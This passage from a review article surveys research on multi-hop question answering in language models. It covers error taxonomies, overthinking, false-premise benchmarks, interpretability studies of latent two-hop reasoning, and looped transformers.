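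| Too many hops, extra ones at the end ("trailing irrelevance") | 3 | Mira Tolvak designed the bridge. She was born in Lenport. Lenport has a large harbour. Answer: Lenport. |
| Too many hops, extra ones earlier ("early irrelevance") | 3 | Peter Arne designed the tunnel. Mira Tolvak designed the bridge. She was born in Lenport. Answer: Lenport. |
| Question misinterpretation | any | The question asks where the bridge is. It is in Tarrow. Answer: Tarrow. |

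The categories describe the chain and ignore the answer. Both traces with too many hops end at Lenport, which is correct.

Annotators also gave each response two yes-or-no marks. Coverage shows whether the model used every document the question requires. The trace that ends at Oskeby has the right number of hops but lacks coverage, because the model never used the passage on Mira Tolvak's birth. Overthinking shows whether the model wasted effort within the gold documents, for example by including background details that do not advance the chain or by checking the same fact more than twice. A model that reads only the two gold passages but confirms three times that Tolvak designed the bridge gets an overthinking mark, even though its chain is fully correct.

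Yadav and colleagues developed this scheme in three versions. The first had four labels: effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty. Annotators could not reliably tell concise reasoning from underthinking, and they used "faulty" for everything that didn't fit the other labels. The second had ten categories based on hop counts and on whether the final answer was correct. Annotators still confused shortcuts with flawed logic, and they also confused invented early steps with misread questions. The final version gave "hop" its strict definition, stopped using the final answer to define categories, and moved repetition into the overthinking mark. Agreement between annotators rose substantially over the three versions, even after correction for chance.

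### What the annotators found

Yadav and colleagues sampled 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Six models answered them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept 1,080 of the 1,440 outputs after removing questions whose passages lacked the answer.

The reported percentages fit a slightly different count, with 68 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, 75 from HotpotQA and 60 from MuSiQue, which would make 1,218 outputs. Either way, a model's result on one benchmark is based on only 60 to 75 answers, so a figure near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points.

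Yadav and colleagues define reasoning fidelity as the share of questions on which a model's hops are fully correct. On 2WikiMultihopQA, most models scored about 80% and nearly always gave the correct answer. On MuSiQue, the larger models scored 45% to 65%, and the smaller ones did poorly on both reasoning chains and answers. The most common fault across the models and benchmarks was taking too many hops, and it was especially frequent on HotpotQA. Yadav and colleagues think that redundant or ambiguous passages lead models to keep exploring when they should stop.

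The type of question mattered as well as the number of facts it required. Between 94% and 100% of chains were fully correct on bridge-comparison questions, although these need four facts. Inference questions, such as those about someone's grandfather, need only two, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's chains on them were fully correct 10% of the time, and it misread the question 30% of the time.

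Within MuSiQue, longer chains went wrong more often. The share of fully correct chains from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 53% at two hops to 16% at three and 9% at four. At four hops, 73% of the small Qwen model's chains and 45% of Claude's had irrelevant hops early on. The four-hop percentages fit a set of only 11 questions, in which case Claude's 45% would be five chains. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found the same general pattern in much longer artificial problems, with a few types of error causing most of the decline in accuracy as hops were added. On one 50-hop task, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name.

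Overthinking was most common on MuSiQue, where annotators marked it in 36.7% to 61.7% of a model's answers, with Claude lowest and the small Qwen model highest. The range was 12.0% to 41.3% on HotpotQA and 19.1% to 41.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Can a faulty chain give a correct answer?

The results of Yadav and colleagues imply that a sizeable share of correct answers come from faulty chains, which contradicts their statement that correct answers come almost exclusively from fully correct ones. If a model answers nearly every 2WikiMultihopQA question correctly and has a fully correct chain on about 80%, roughly one in five of its correct answers must come from a faulty chain. The gap between accuracy and fidelity is widest for DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, where accuracy was very high and fidelity substantially lower. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly but has fully correct chains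 on 50% must reach the correct answer through a faulty chain on at least 30% of the questions.

The scheme's strictness probably explains most of this. A chain with trailing irrelevance contains every hop of the gold chain, so it will usually lead to the correct answer, but it lowers fidelity as much as a wrong hop does. DeepSeek-R1 had this fault on 37% of inference questions. The results better fit the paper's weaker claim that a chain with a missing hop rarely leads to a correct answer. That claim is also compatible with the deletion tests in *REALHOP*, where models usually still answered correctly after losing the evidence for a hop, because a model may write out a hop whenever the evidence is there, even if it could have answered without it.

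The paper makes a similar mistake about overthinking. It reports that overthinking almost always ends in a wrong answer on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. But annotators marked overthinking in at least 19% of every model's answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, and most models answered nearly all the questions in that dataset correctly. More plausibly, most of the few wrong answers showed overthinking, so overthinking could be a symptom of a hard question rather than the cause of the error.

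### Handing the labelling to a model

A person needed about four minutes to annotate one MuSiQue response. To speed this up, Yadav and colleagues gave the annotators' guidelines to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which first listed the hops in a response and then chose a category. It was about 20 times faster than people. They report that it matched the human annotators on 74% of hops and on 50% to 75% of labels. Their results for individual models show a wider range of agreement on labels, in percent:

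| Benchmark | Lowest of the six models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 73.5 | 92.6 | 85.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.3 | 76.0 | 69.8 |
| MuSiQue | 46.6 | 78.3 | 65.4 |

The agreement on 2WikiMultihopQA is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it appears, because people labelled about 80% of the chains "fully correct". A judge that always chose that label would agree with them about 80% of the time.

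A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but not of the judge's mistakes, which are more common for some models than others. On MuSiQue, the judge agreed with people on 46.6% of the small Qwen model's responses and 76.6% of Claude's. An automatic comparison of those two models would therefore partly measure how easily the judge can label their reasoning. The judge could pick out responses for people to read, or detect large differences, but it is not accurate enough to rank models whose error rates differ by a few percentage points.

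### Failing to find evidence and failing to combine it

The seven categories describe the errors visible in a chain but don't explain their causes. When a model names Mira Tolvak and then gives her brother's birthplace, it may have overlooked the passage about her, or it may have read both passages and combined the wrong facts. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) has a smaller scheme that separates some of these causes. Its categories include choosing the wrong passage at the start, finding the right passage but failing to extract the bridge entity, and inventing facts. An annotator who sees only the written steps may still have to guess which category applies.

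In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang and colleagues instead used an experiment to distinguish recognition failures, in which a model overlooks the evidence, from synthesis failures, in which it cannot connect the evidence. They repeated their test with two gold documents among 18, adding this sentence to the prompt: "The answer is in Document X and Document Y." In the matched version, X and Y were the gold documents. If a model then answered a question it had failed before, it had missed the facts but could combine them. In the unmatched version, the sentence named at least one wrong document, to test how easily it misled the model.

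On two-hop MuSiQue questions, the matched sentence raised every model's exact-match score at every position. The gain was 1.7 to 7.3 points when both gold documents were in the first third of the list, and 4.8 to 12.1 points when both were in the middle or last third. The models had therefore overlooked evidence they could use.

Recognition is still not the main problem overall. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5% when it received only the two gold documents and an average of 23.3% with the 16 distractors added. The matched sentence recovered about ten points of that 17-point drop. But even with only the gold documents, the model failed about 60% of the questions. Exact match is strict, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that softer scoring would add 8 to 15 points. That would still leave about half the questions wrong, more than the distractors account for. The ten points are also an upper estimate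 of the recognition failures, because naming two of the 18 documents makes the rest of the task easier.

The distance between the two gold documents had little effect on the score. Varying it while keeping both in the same third of the list changed the score by 1.9 points on average, whereas moving both to another third changed it by 8.3. When the documents were in different thirds, the score was close to the score for the worse third. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both in the first third, 18.7% with both in the middle third and 21.5% with one in each. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", because the document that is hardest to notice limits the reasoning chain.

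Some of their other results fit this less well. On 2WikiMultihopQA's compositional questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% when one gold document came first in the opening third of the list and the other came first in the middle third, but 24.6% when each came last in its third. The higher score is close to the 34.6% it averaged with both documents in the opening third, so having one in the middle third hardly lowered it. Putting a document at the very start of the list may help more than just putting it in the opening third.

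Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with and without extended reasoning. With it, the model scored about as well among distractors as it did on the gold documents alone, but it wrote about six times as many tokens. It still missed some evidence, since the matched sentence added 2.6 to 5.3 points on MuSiQue. When the model received only the gold documents, extended reasoning raised its MuSiQue score from 42.5% to 44.7% and left its *NeoQA* score at 71.6%. Extended reasoning therefore improved the model's ability to find the facts much more than its ability to combine them. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the balance may differ in the strongest current models.

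### False premises inside a chain

All of these error schemes assume that the question has a valid answer. If the question contains a false claim, the model should point out the hop where the chain breaks.

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested this with 700 multiple-choice questions, ten for each combination of seven countries and ten topics. Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the questions from Wikipedia articles, and reviewers corrected them and checked that each contained a falsehood. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The first hop leads to the 2016 Games in Rio, but the second fails because Iran's only freestyle gold there was Hassan Yazdani's in the 74 kg class. The options are Yazdani, two other Iranian wrestlers and "I do not know", which is the only correct choice.

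A model that chose "I do not know" then had to give a reason, either missing knowledge or false information in the question. The table gives the scores for both tasks in percent.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Identified the falsehood as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 1 |
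| DeepSeek 7B | 5 | 6 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first task, so four of the six models did worse than chance, presumably because the false options were plausible. GPT-4o's second score is higher than its first, which cannot happen if both are shares of all 700 questions. If the second score is a share of the "I do not know" answers, even Claude recognised the falsehood in only about 11% of questions.

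Shafiei and colleagues asked the models for only the number of an option, so the models could not work through the hops in writing. The researchers also asked four of the models for a brief explanation with the answer. Claude again scored 46%, and GPT-4o scored 20%. Every question contains a falsehood, so the test cannot show whether a model that objects more often would also object to questions without one.

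Newer models still struggle with questions whose reasoning chain breaks. For *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions that break at a known point in the chain because of a false premise, an unknowable fact or missing context. They tested ten models with extended reasoning switched off, allowing up to eight Wikipedia searches. A response counted as correct only if the model declined to answer, or qualified its answer, for the right reason. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, did so on 42.9% of the questions. Another model judged the responses and agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 86 responses.

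GPT-5.4 responded correctly to 38.5% of questions with the fault in the last step, 16.7% with it in the first step and 7.8% with it in the middle. A model seems less likely to stop when it has resolved the earlier hops and still has another to look up.

One question asks for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough evidence to show that Isaac Newton had no pop hits, but the model continued for another 15,248 tokens and gave the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John. With search, models abandoned between 20% and 67% of the correct refusals they had made without it, and corrected only 4% to 17% of their other responses.

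### What newer models have improved

In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) measured separate parts of the reasoning in nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models three tasks based on all 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set. In the first, the model received every sub-question with its answer and only had to identify which steps depended on which. In the second, it received the sub-questions and had to answer them and cite the supporting passages. In the third, it had to produce all the steps from the question and the passages. The figures are F1 scores for the first two tasks and the share of gold steps recovered for the third, all as percentages.

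| Model | Linking given steps | Answering given sub-questions | Gold steps recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 38.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 62.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.5 | 41.9 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 99.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 46.8 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.4 | 69.7 | 96.0 |

The newer models rarely make mistakes in linking the steps they are given, and they seldom leave one out. On four-hop questions, Llama-3.1-70B produced on average one step too few. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced about 0.2 steps too many on average, whatever the number of hops, so a mild form of the extra-hop fault remains. However, listing sub-questions is not the same as reasoning freely, and some questions can sensibly be broken down in more than one way.

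Models are still weakest at answering the individual steps, and extended reasoning helps, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. This weakness is probably smaller than the scores indicate. GPT-5 scored lower on answers than the older Llama-3.1-70B but higher on citing the right passages, 85.3 against 81.3. It may have found the facts but worded them differently from the gold answers.

When the models had to produce everything themselves, each had a different most common error. Llama-3.1-70B gave too few steps on 34.7% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the wrong evidence on 18.7%. GPT-5 connected the right steps incorrectly on 17.5%, even though it linked steps almost perfectly when they were given to it.

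Recent reasoning models still write far more than they need. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after their provisional answer first matched their final one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates the redundant share at 41% to 74% for six models, and reports that later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. Both studies defined overthinking more broadly than Yadav and colleagues did, and neither focused on multi-hop questions.

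A model may use the excess text to check its evidence, as Qwen3-8B appeared to do among the distractors, so stopping it sooner could also remove useful checks. *AdaptR1* (2026) describes a model that learned when to skip its reasoning between searches on multi-hop questions. Skipping removed circular passages in some cases and made the answer worse in others.

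## Joining facts without writing the steps

A model can answer a two-hop question by latent reasoning, without writing any steps. Researchers have mostly studied this with closed-book questions. They test whether a model that knows two facts can join them, and they read and alter its internal states to find out how.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave the problem its usual measure in 2022. They asked models two-hop questions and, separately, the sub-questions, and counted the failures that missing knowledge could not explain:

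compositionality gap = (questions with every sub-question right but the whole question wrong) / (questions with every sub-question right)

Suppose a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 50 of 100 questions, but gets the whole question wrong for 20 of those 50. Its gap is 20/50, or 40%. The other 50 questions do not count, even if the model guessed some of them correctly.

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate that Press and colleagues found at about 40%. Larger models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family knew more of the single facts, but their failure rate was no lower. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as holding up to 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3 model.

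Writing out the steps narrowed the gap. Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, a prompting method in which the model writes and answers follow-up questions before giving a final answer. This turns the second hop into an ordinary single-hop question. A chain of thought had the same effect in *Omanic*.

The gap controls for missing knowledge but not for shortcuts. A model may complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because many pages mention the song and Ono together. Such answers make the gap look smaller than it is.

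### Where a network looks up each fact

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention carries information from one token to another. An MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, then adds more information, including much of the model's stored factual knowledge. The model computes its next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

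Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced two-hop questions through six models of 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They generated 82,020 questions from Wikidata and, for each model, discarded those it could answer without the whole chain. For example, they discarded "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions where it got both facts right separately but the joined answer wrong.

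The researchers used Patchscopes to find out what a hidden state contains. This method copies the state into a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, where it replaces the final name in the list. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state encodes John Lennon.

The bridge entity was readable at the word "Imagine", where the first hop ends, in 41% to 78% of cases, almost always in the early layers. The final answer became readable at the last word of the prompt, usually some layers later. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information passing from "Imagine" to the last word in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that the network identifies the bridge, carries it to the end of the prompt and looks up the second fact there.

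Li and colleagues found the same order in Llama 2 7B with the logit lens, a method that feeds a middle layer's hidden state directly into the network's output stage to see which words it makes most probable. When they erased the bridge entity's trace from the hidden states, the correct answer became less probable. This is stronger evidence than reading the states, because it shows the network uses the bridge entity.

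They then sorted the errors on 200 two-hop examples from MQuAKE, a benchmark that marks every intermediate entity. Four patterns covered 77%.

| What went wrong | The question asked for | Model's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge never formed clearly | the nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" (American) | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% |
| The model stopped at the bridge | the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen | France | 36% |
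| The model ignored the second relation | the capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Los Angeles or New York | 14% |
| The model skipped the bridge | the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia (England) | Italy | 12% |

In the last example, the model apparently went straight from Chinaglia to Italy and ignored football. In the "Work from Home" example, the bridge, the United States, emerged only in the last layer, so the model had no layers left in which to look up its capital.

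### When the bridge comes too late

A model that answers immediately runs through its layers once for each word it produces. If it stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in layer 10 and does not identify Lennon until layer 20, it has already passed the layer it needs. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reason from this constraint alone that if each fact sat in one randomly chosen layer, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so a model should join about half of the pairs it knows. It should do better if it stores some facts in several layers.

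Biran and colleagues tested the idea by back-patching. They recorded a hidden state from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the correct answer in 32% to 66% of the cases that the model had failed.

These percentages are upper estimates. Biran and colleagues counted a success if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer network has nearly 500 combinations, so some successes may be due to chance. They say back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

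The timing of the bridge also explains only part of the failures. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared about three layers later in failed cases than in correct ones (layer 11.9 against 8.9), but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failed cases. For the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last word than at the end of the first hop, which suggests that the second look-up fails more often than the first.

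### When the answer appears before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues challenged the idea that networks resolve hops in order. They pointed out that most of the evidence came from two-hop questions, and applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with up to four hops. For questions that the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject, and the average layer at which the final answer became readable at the last word.

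| Hops | GPT-J 6B: bridge | GPT-J 6B: answer | Llama 3 8B: bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the bridge becomes readable before the answer in both models, as Biran and colleagues found. With four hops, Llama 3's answer becomes readable before the bridge it supposedly depends on. GPT-J's averages never show this reversal, although its four-hop averages come from only 42 questions. Liu and colleagues report that the reversal also becomes more common with more hops when they count individual questions.

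They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in the later layers selects among them. An early trace of the answer would then work like an intuition that the later layers may confirm. Their experiments with corrupted hidden states suggest that these early traces influence the answer, and that this influence is stronger in weaker models and on longer questions.

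An early trace could also be a guess from the wording of the question. Liu and colleagues chose questions by whether the model answered the whole and its parts correctly, but did not apply the filter that Biran and colleagues used against shortcuts. A four-hop question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers, and the network can favour one before it has identified anybody. The result is good evidence that networks do not always work through long chains in layer order, but weaker evidence about how they combine facts when no shortcut is available.

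### Ruling out recall

A correct answer given without written steps shows that a model joined two facts only if its training data did not already join them. One precaution is to discard every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in the training data. When researchers did this in 2024, the results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. Among questions whose separate facts they knew, the best models answered about 80% correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born. Such a filter cannot be complete, because training data is hard to search and companies seldom release it.

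Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They wanted to know how far people can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, which depends on how much the model can do without writing. They made up 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the joined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the joined question for the other 243.

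The models learned the single facts, and when they wrote out the steps, they did well on new questions that joined those facts. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to help, and both failed. In one, they trained the first fact of each chain into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher layers, so that the facts were in the right order. In the other, they rewarded the network for forming the bridge entity in a middle layer. The order of storage therefore cannot be the only obstacle.

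The results changed when the facts were not both new and separate:

- **Both facts in one training document.** Llama 3 8B could then answer some joined questions. Balesni and colleagues note that it may have learned to link Russ directly to Showing, which would not be a join.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model again had some success, even with ten unrelated chains mixed in. Attention can reach both facts in the text, so the network does not have to retrieve either from memory.
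- **One invented fact and one real one.** They taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked for the release year of that language.

The mixed case is the most informative because Nadia is fictional, so no text could have linked her to Scala's release year. The model still answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps. It recalled the real fact about 65% of the time, so it joined the two facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. This is clear evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, although the rate is low.

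Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail to join the facts because the bridge entity has two roles. "Hay" is an output when the model learns who Russ's spouse is, and an input when it learns where Hay was born. A network might represent the name differently in each role, so that the result of the first look-up could not be used to start the second. Writing out the intermediate step would remove the mismatch, because the model writes the name as output and then reads it as input. They could not explain why models could join the facts when the second one was real.

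### What small models learn from their training data

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented entities and relations, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned every individual fact. Some facts, which can be called practised facts, also appeared inside two-hop training examples, while the others appeared only by themselves. The researchers then tested the model on new combinations of facts.

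| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect accuracy after long training |
| seen only alone | practised | clear gains, later in training |
| practised | seen only alone | close to chance |
| seen only alone | seen only alone | close to chance |

Only the second fact determines whether the network can join the two at all. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the different roles of the network's layers. By layer 5, the network has a stable internal representation of the bridge entity, whichever fact led to it. When they replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from another fact, a well-trained network still answered correctly.

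The upper layers then have to combine the bridge with the second relation. Training on an isolated fact never teaches them to do this, because the lower layers find the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. A simple linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single-hop questions, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the isolated facts in the form of hidden states, without any two-hop examples, accuracy on the two failing rows rose substantially.

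This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. A model's training data probably contains many texts that refer to Scala indirectly and then give a fact about it, so the model has been trained on the second look-up even though Nadia is new. In the fully invented chains, the training data never used Hay's birthplace as a second step. Zhang and colleagues worked with a small network and artificial symbols, so the match is suggestive evidence, not proof, that large models fail for the same reason.

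Karmim and colleagues (June 2026) studied the same question using ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on the biographies. The models answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but almost no two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend has their birthday.

The researchers then added two-hop text about one group of people to the training data, in nine combinations of formats. Each person's friends and enemies belonged to that person's group, so the held-out people never appeared in any chain. After further training on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, the models correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. Accuracy for the held-out people stayed at 1% to 2% in every condition. Three-hop accuracy was just as low for both groups.

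The wording of the extra text also mattered. Sentences that named the friend did not help by themselves, with accuracy at 2%. Sentences that left the friend unnamed raised it to 54%, and the same information written as triples raised it to 71%. Sentences that leave the friend unnamed match the test more closely, but they may also state the joined fact outright, such as when someone's friend was born, and a model can repeat that without joining anything. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

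Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested much larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens of real web text. The prompt contains every fact needed. It gives three people's birth years, links three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asks for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

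Every model was at least 99.1% accurate at repeating a birth year stated directly in the prompt. On the two-hop version, nearly all of them stayed within five points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. Since the test requires no recall, these models' difficulty was in joining the facts. They had no further training after the web text, and Allen-Zhu expects larger models trained on more data to do better.

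### What large models can do

In a January 2026 test, large commercial models had to immediately answer questions that chained real facts together. In each question, the model must recall a number and use it to identify something else, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A three-hop question might require the model to add 1900 to someone's age at death, identify who won an Oscar for a film released in that year, and then recall when the winner was born.

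Because these links are arbitrary, it is unlikely that any text states the answer. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The test avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so familiar that a network may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson rather than look him up.

Some runs added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more tokens on which to compute before it replies. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

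| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model scored much above chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.

The scores include questions where the model did not know one of the facts, so they understate how often it could join facts it did know. When two-hop questions used better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini's figures are also somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users switch off its reasoning. The test used a workaround and marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

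Adding two recalled numbers is easier than following a chain, because the network can look up both at the same time. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao suggested that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and asked whether any model could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death this way by 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 never did.

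Detkov, Karish and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), with extended reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six Wikidata facts and dropped any chain where two non-neighbouring entities had a direct link. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they used only chains in which the model could state every fact. Models from three open families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. Their compositionality gap at two hops was therefore 36% to 63%, no better than the 40% measured in 2022, although the filtering probably makes these questions harder.

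The same models did far better with the facts in the prompt. When those facts used invented names and were mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Accuracy fell quickly with more hops. Kimi, the strongest of the three, scored 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. When the prompt used real names, the models could also use their memory, and they scored 36% to 71% at six hops.

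A second test in *ImplicitHop* shows that accuracy depends heavily on the form of the chain. The models received a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. They correctly named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each point has about three neighbours, so a model has to follow several branches at once and rule out points reachable in one step. In the Wikidata chains, by contrast, each hop has a single answer.

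### Running the layers more than once

If a network fails because it finds the bridge only after the layers that could use it, running those layers again should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this by making the top four layers of their small transformer share weights with the bottom four, which in effect runs one four-layer block twice. The second run can use any fact the first could, and the looped network answered all four kinds of two-hop question in their table.

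Looping does not remove every obstacle. In other experiments, the bridge entity was almost perfectly readable after the first run, but its hidden state did not resemble the network's representation of that name as an input word. Realigning the two nearly closed the remaining gap without further training. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a network represents the bridge differently as an output and as an input.

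OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, according to Fortune (2026). Such a network feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block without writing anything into the chain of thought. *ImplicitHop* tested only open models, but separate tests suggest that Astra is much better than its predecessors at joining facts without writing the steps. To answer one family of questions, a model must identify the inventor after whom a city's airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each row below adds a hop before the city. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the API reported no reasoning tokens.

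| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how many such questions it can answer. The examples were also picked from 24 because they were instructive. A broader set of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, without writing out steps, probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast from the same project was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra gained most on tasks that need several steps in sequence,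 including multi-hop look-up.

The loop may not explain the gain, because Astra probably differs from Sol in other ways too, and OpenAI attributes the gain to Astra's greater general ability. Comparing two models that differ only in looping would settle the matter, but researchers have so far done this only at a much smaller scale.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The small models failed on facts they had seen only in isolation. The January test of large models instead used facts such as atomic numbers, Oscar winners and famous people's ages at death. These appear on countless web pages, many of which use them to reach another fact. By Zhang and colleagues' account, a network has therefore practised using them as the second step, and may join them even in combinations that nobody has written down. Like the small models, GPT-4o, a large model, failed to join two new facts that Balesni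 and colleagues taught it separately. Models may have the same trouble with facts that someone has edited into them.

Size and the amount of training matter as well. Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would not change their result, relying partly on the 2022 finding that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. The rise from GPT-4's 9.7% to Gemini 3 Pro's 60% suggests that finding was specific to the GPT-3 family. The rise does not isolate the effect of size, since the companies do not disclose how these models differ. It also does not bear on the result for the held-out people, because the January test had no comparable group.

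Llama 3 8B is about the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest models, yet it joined some facts from a prompt. The version that Balesni and colleagues tested had also been trained further to follow instructions, and the later Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu's largest models. The two prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but a model's size alone evidently does not determine whether it learns to join facts.

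The large models succeed only part of the time. Gemini 3 Pro missed 40% of two-hop questions, and its accuracy fell to 34% at three hops and to near chance at four. One would expect this pattern from a network that can join facts but has a limited number of layers in which to do it.

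## Editing one fact and testing what follows from it

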